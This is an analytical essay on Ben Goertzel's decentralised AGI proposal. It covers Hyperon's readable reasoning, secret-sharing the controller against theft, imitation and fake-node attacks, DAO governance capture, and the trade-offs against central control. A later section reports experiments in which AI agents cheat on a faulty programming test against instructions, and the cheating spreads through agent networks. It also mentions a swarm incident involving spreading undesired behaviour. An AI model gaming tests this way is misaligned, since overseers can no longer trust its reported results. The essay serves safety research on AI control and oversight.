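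2. If anyone can copy the AI and run it alone, humanity's safety depends on the worst person who does. If copies work badly outside the network, it depends on how well people govern the network.
3. If a small group can cheaply rebuild what the network does, the network loses its lead. If the network improves faster as more people join, it keeps the lead.
4. If defenders can detect and contain an attack in time, that lead protects people. If one attack can do irreversible harm, it may not.

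Observability and the speed of takeoff matter throughout, because people can only respond to what they notice in time. Stewardship matters most if the network succeeds, since whoever governs it will then have enormous power.

On every branch, someone still has to build a system that stays above the floor and show that it does. Goertzel argues only that his design offers the best odds, because more people could see problems and correct them.

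### How Hyperon would work

A language model stores its knowledge in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, whereas Hyperon keeps much of its knowledge in the Atomspace, a large graph of concepts and the links between them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes several components that work on this graph, including Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which draw uncertain conclusions from it, and a component that decides which parts deserve attention.

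Suppose PLN inferred that a drug might slow ageing in people. It could list its premises, for example that a certain gene is unusually active in long-lived flies and that humans have a similar gene. A biologist who knew that humans had no similar gene could see which conclusions to discard.

Hyperon also contains neural networks, which Goertzel prefers to train by a method called predictive coding. Each part of the network learns mostly from its neighbours, so the computers running it need to communicate less than with current methods. If this works at scale, scattered machines could do work that now requires a data centre.

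He distinguishes his plan from publishing a model's weights. Anyone who downloads an ordinary open model can train away its safety limits and run it alone. Someone who copied Hyperon's code would lack the network's constantly updated knowledge, its other agents and its record of which agents are reliable. The copy would fall further behind as the network grew.

### Splitting up the controller

A thief might still copy whatever makes the network intelligent. Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a way to protect the controller that chooses each reasoning step. Choosing these steps is the hardest part of scaling logic-based AI. With ten possible steps at each stage, there are ten billion chains of ten steps, most of them useless.

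Hyperon would learn to choose steps by recording which earlier ones had worked. Goertzel expects a controller that has learned from many fields, such as biology and finance, to reason much better than one trained on a single field, so a thief who took only one field's records would gain little. Such learning can be slow to start because, as Goertzel and colleagues point out, a system has to succeed at least once before it can learn what success looks like. That first success may be difficult to achieve when the task is to prove that a change to its own code is an improvement.

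Goertzel would divide the controller by secret sharing, which splits information so that only a large enough group can recover it. To hide the number 7, for example, you can draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give three people one point each, at heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but one person can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. With a more complicated curve, you can require a larger group.

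The group can also calculate with secrets without revealing them. Suppose the same three people also hold points on a second line, y = 5 + x, at heights 6, 7 and 8. Each person adds their own two heights, which gives 16, 20 and 24. These new points lie on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, so the group can find the sum of 7 and 5 without revealing either number. This is a simple case of secure multiparty computation. More complicated calculations are possible, but the people must exchange many more messages.

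In Goertzel's scheme, a group of computers, or nodes, would each hold a share of the controller. When an agent needed its next step, the nodes would compute it together and reveal only the result, such as an instruction to check a premise or refuse the task. No machine would ever hold the whole controller in readable form.

Because this is slow, he would use it only for a small number of important choices and run everything else normally. Which nodes were needed would depend on the task. A question that combined biology, chemistry and security might need trusted nodes from each field, along with independent checkers, while a trivial question might need none. He thinks the network would lose little capability, because there are usually many good ways to reason about a hard problem. The designers can set a largest acceptable loss, ε, and choose the hardest method to copy among those that perform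 within ε of the best. This works only if at least one of those methods is hard to copy.

The scheme has to keep everything an attacker could extract below a danger threshold. Let W be the live network, and let E be anything an attacker with budget B could steal or reconstruct within time T. This includes copied files, corrupted nodes and imitations of the controller. Cap measures capability at tasks that could lead to catastrophe, and θ_cat is the level at which a detached system becomes dangerous. If Fork(B, T) is the highest value of Cap(E) that the attacker can reach, the condition is

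Fork(B, T) < θ_cat < Cap(W)

The whole network can be above the threshold, but every part that somebody could steal has to stay below it.

The part of the network that thieves can steal may become dangerous even if the network stays far more capable. Suppose the danger threshold is 100, the network's capability is 1,000 and a thief can extract 1% of it, or 10. After four doublings, the network's capability is 16,000 and the thief can extract 160, which is above the threshold even though the network is still a hundred times as capable. For the scheme to stay safe as the network improves itself, the share that thieves can extract must shrink about as fast as the network's capability grows.

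### The limits Goertzel concedes

Goertzel regards imitation as the main remaining attack. Someone could watch the controller's choices for a long time and train a copy to make similar ones. To counter this, Goertzel would limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and make the controller depend on information that keeps changing. But the more useful the network is to honest participants, the more of the controller's choices they have to see. Companies already train models on their rivals' outputs, so such an attack is realistic.

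The scheme also doesn't stop an authorised group from asking the controller to do something terrible. Cryptography only ensures that the group has enough members, so the network would still need rules about which tasks to refuse.

Fake identities are a related problem. Suppose a network has 100 honest nodes and requires two-thirds of all nodes to approve a step. An attacker who registers 200 fake nodes controls two-thirds of the total and can approve anything. Goertzel's scheme therefore needs a reliable way to identify fake nodes. Even then, a single debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form could defeat the scheme.

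The last and perhaps most serious limit is that the protection is weak at first, because the network has not yet accumulated the shared experience that makes it hard to copy. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel encourages many groups to build and modify their own versions of his agents, and calls these parallel forks "a feature rather than a nuisance". This is a sensible way to do research, but if one of the groups reached AGI, it could have a dangerous system of its own before the network offered any protection.

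### An AGI nobody has built

Much of this argument depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. Goertzel's current agents, OmegaClaw, combine language models with Hyperon's memory and reasoning. He describes them as "not yet an AGI" and says their ability to drive a cycle of self-improvement "remains to be demonstrated". ASI:Chain was still running only on a development network, which Forkast considers a substantial risk to the plan. The scheme also relies on one programming language, MeTTa, for both the AI's reasoning and the blockchain's contracts, but the ASI Alliance's undated page *asi chain* lists MeTTa as an option "to be added shortly".

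Meanwhile, companies with large data centres may be closer to AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived." He gave no definition or test. But Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of a test in which agents must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals for themselves, and 99.9% on a version that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

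If the first AGI comes from a data centre, Goertzel is wrong about the start of his decision path but could still be right later. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. Central control might then work for governments for several years before it stops working.

Hyperon would shorten that first period if it succeeded. Goertzel writes that the chokepoint disappears "in the world this architecture brings about", so his project would partly cause the loss of central control as well as respond to it. Anyone who thinks governments could make good use of a few years of control has reason to hope that Hyperon takes longer. Goertzel can fairly answer that others would eventually find similar methods and might release them with no safeguards. But he has worked on this approach for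 decades without reaching AGI, which suggests that the methods may not be easy to find.

### Whether the reasoning would stay readable

Readable reasoning would be an advantage over current models, but only if people could read enough of it. A reviewer who took one second per step would need about 35 eight-hour days to read a chain of a million steps. Software could check that every step followed PLN's rules, but not that the premises were true or that PLN had estimated their uncertainty correctly. If PLN treated 100 independent premises as certain when each was only 99% likely, it would assign high confidence to a plan whose premises had only a 37% chance of all being true.

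Some of Hyperon would also be hard for people to read even in short passages, because it includes neural networks. OmegaClaw still relies on language models, though Goertzel is gradually moving control from them to the Atomspace. Goertzel and colleagues expect versions beyond the human level to start redesigning themselves fairly rapidly, down to their core algorithms. Reviewers would then be reading arguments that followed rules they had not written and might not understand.

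The scheme against copying makes this harder by hiding the controller. A controller that never searched for evidence against a plan could still produce a readable argument for that plan. Reviewers could see the evidence it had considered, but could not inspect the controller to find out why it had not searched for the rest. Goertzel's design does include audit records and a way to prove selected facts about hidden data, which would help reviewers who knew what to ask. But making an AI hard to steal still conflicts with making it easy to inspect, even on a decentralised network.

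Even if each change were small and readable, people would not always have warning of a leap in capability. Goertzel proposes adding one mechanism to OmegaClaw at a time and testing each version against the last. But he also expects that ten components might sometimes "suddenly click together" and produce a gain that no smaller set could. People could then see clearly from the record which change caused the leap, but perhaps only after it had happened.

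### One irreversible attack

A network that is ahead in almost everything could still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Goertzel himself gives the example that an AGI one-tenth as capable as the global network might be enough for a group to design a disease that killed most of humanity while the group hid in a bunker. Defenders need to detect and contain every kind of attack, because attackers need only a temporary advantage in one.

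Thinking quickly wouldn't necessarily save the defenders. Suppose 1,000 people had caught a new disease by the time anyone noticed it, and the number doubled every three days. If nothing slowed the spread, the total would reach a billion in two months. The network might design a vaccine on the first day, but people would still have to test it, make it and deliver it to most of the world.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls cheap, simple instructions for such attacks "recipes for ruin", an idea much like Bostrom's black balls. He thinks people will probably discover some, and that superintelligence would make this happen much sooner. He also argues that the power an AI confers matters most, because even a perfectly obedient AI could be disastrous if a doomsday cult controlled it.

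Goertzel replies that keeping AGI secret doesn't reliably prevent such attacks either, since spies steal secrets and rivals reverse-engineer products. But even a temporary delay could help, and this is probably the best argument against making powerful AI widely available as early as possible. Nielsen points out that whether a recipe would be ruinous depends partly on people's existing defences. A disease that could devastate one population might be harmless to an immune one. If a few years of restricted access gave governments time to improve ventilation and build vaccine factories, the same knowledge would be less dangerous by the time it spread.

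### Networks as immune systems

For less drastic attacks, Goertzel compares a decentralised network to an immune system, with "thousands of independent eyes" that find problems and share the fixes. Vaid tried something similar in his work on cheating, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbours submitted in the previous round. One of the tests for the code was wrong, so a correct program would fail it, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code.

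Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% three rounds after it first appeared. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some problems may have tempted more agents to cheat, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the cheating. But Vaid's experiments with smaller teams changed only what agents could see, and they show that seeing a cheat can cause others to copy it.

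Honest agents helped when they posted warnings, and cheating in those networks reached only 12%. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody posted a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the record had not labelled it that way.

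These results are evidence against the idea that agents will stop bad behaviour just because they can see one another's work. They are weaker evidence about a network with many different kinds of AI, because every agent in the large networks ran the same model, and copies of one model can hardly check each other independently. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. A few such agents might protect a mixed network if they could warn the others early enough.

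The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the cheat, all the tasks involved programming, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. He also didn't test how well a network could resist an outside attacker, which is a large part of what Goertzel has in mind.

Still, they suggest some ways to design a network. For example, before accepting work, it should put the work through hidden tests and let agents warn one another. Vaid also asks whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. Removing them would be awkward on a blockchain, whose records are supposed to be permanent, although the network could store the code elsewhere.

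Closed laboratories have the same problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that spread through a swarm of OpenAI agents. So far there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop it. The agents most likely to see the bad suggestions may already have been looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how strongly the behaviour spread. But the laboratory owned the computers and could shut the agents down.

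### Who would control the network

A network with no owner still needs a way to make decisions. The closest existing examples are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens that give them votes. Members can delegate their votes to someone else.

In practice, a few people often hold most of the votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) found that across 52 DAOs, the largest delegate held an average of 45% of the delegated votes. In the median DAO, the two largest together held a majority. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) measured inequality in several major DAOs on a scale from 0, where everyone has equal power, to 1, where one person has it all. Every score for voting power was above 0.94. Large delegates would need few allies if they worked together, though these figures don't show that they do.

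Designers often made voting power more concentrated by adding features meant to improve security or participation. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), which covers 48 DAOs, reports this effect for token registration, delegation and staking (locking up tokens as a deposit). Goertzel's network would use staking too.

Goertzel admits that large token holders could capture such a network and that he has no proven solution. He hopes to give more weight to participants with good reputations and to set constitutional limits on what a majority can do. Reputation would help if it tracked good judgement, but somebody has to decide how to measure it. The constitution would also have to be hard to amend, or a captured majority could remove the limits. Secret sharing would not protect against a captured majority, because that majority would be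 authorised to use the controller.

Existing AI networks are less decentralised than they may appear. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) found that many of them resemble ordinary AI services with tokens added for payment and voting. SingularityNET's blockchain handled payments and reputations, but the AI models ran elsewhere, and a foundation led strategy alongside the token holders' votes. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon as mainly the work of a small group that had operated in "a somewhat insular manner". Most new technologies start with small teams, but this means control would be most concentrated early on, when the protection against copying would also be weakest.

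Keeping the participants together is also difficult. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that one of the three founders of the alliance behind ASI:Chain left abruptly in October 2025. The freedom to leave gives members some protection against bad leaders, but a network that relies on its size to stay ahead of thieves would become less safe if many left.

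### The case for central control

A great advantage of central control is that there are fewer actors to check. Outside evaluators can work inside three or four laboratories, but not in a million homes. Central control also means that fewer people could use a dangerous AI to cause a catastrophe. Goertzel's network would count as a single operator in this respect, but only as long as nobody could extract a copy of a dangerous AI from it.

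A central organisation's executives can also pause its AI simply by giving the order, as OpenAI's did with its most capable models in September. In a network where 67 of 100 nodes must cooperate to run the controller, any 34 can block it by refusing. A worried minority could use this power to stop the controller, but so could saboteurs. Even then, the rest of the AI, which runs outside the protected layer, could keep running.

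Central control concentrates power and creates a single point of failure. A thief who stole a laboratory's weights would have everything needed to run its model. A company's leaders could also abuse the AI or make a disastrous mistake, and outsiders might find out too late. Goertzel argues that companies ultimately serve their shareholders and states seek their own dominance, so both put human welfare second. He adds that whoever holds the weights can train a defensive AI to attack. Central control also requires a large sacrifice from poorer countries, because giving up AI, unlike giving up nuclear weapons, might deprive them of a source of prosperity.

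Suppose a central project has a 5% chance of losing a dangerous copy to thieves and, independently, a 10% chance that its leaders abuse their power. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. A network with a 20% chance of losing a dangerous copy and a 5% chance of capture has a 76% chance of avoiding both. If secret sharing cut its theft risk to 5%, that would rise to 90%, making the network safer. These numbers are invented, but either design could easily be the safer one, and the answer can depend on how well the network prevents copying. Nobody has yet shown that secret sharing can protect an AGI from being copied, and the evidence from DAOs suggests that 5% is an optimistic estimate of the network's risk of capture.

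People could also use secret sharing without building a global network. Several governments could jointly develop an AI in a few closely monitored data centres and divide the key that unlocks its weights, so that none of them could start it alone. This would keep the number of sites small while preventing any one government from taking control. The governments would still need to trust the machines once the AI was running, since computing every step of a large model jointly would be far too slow. They would also have to agree to build it together, and the United States and China are far from such an agreement.
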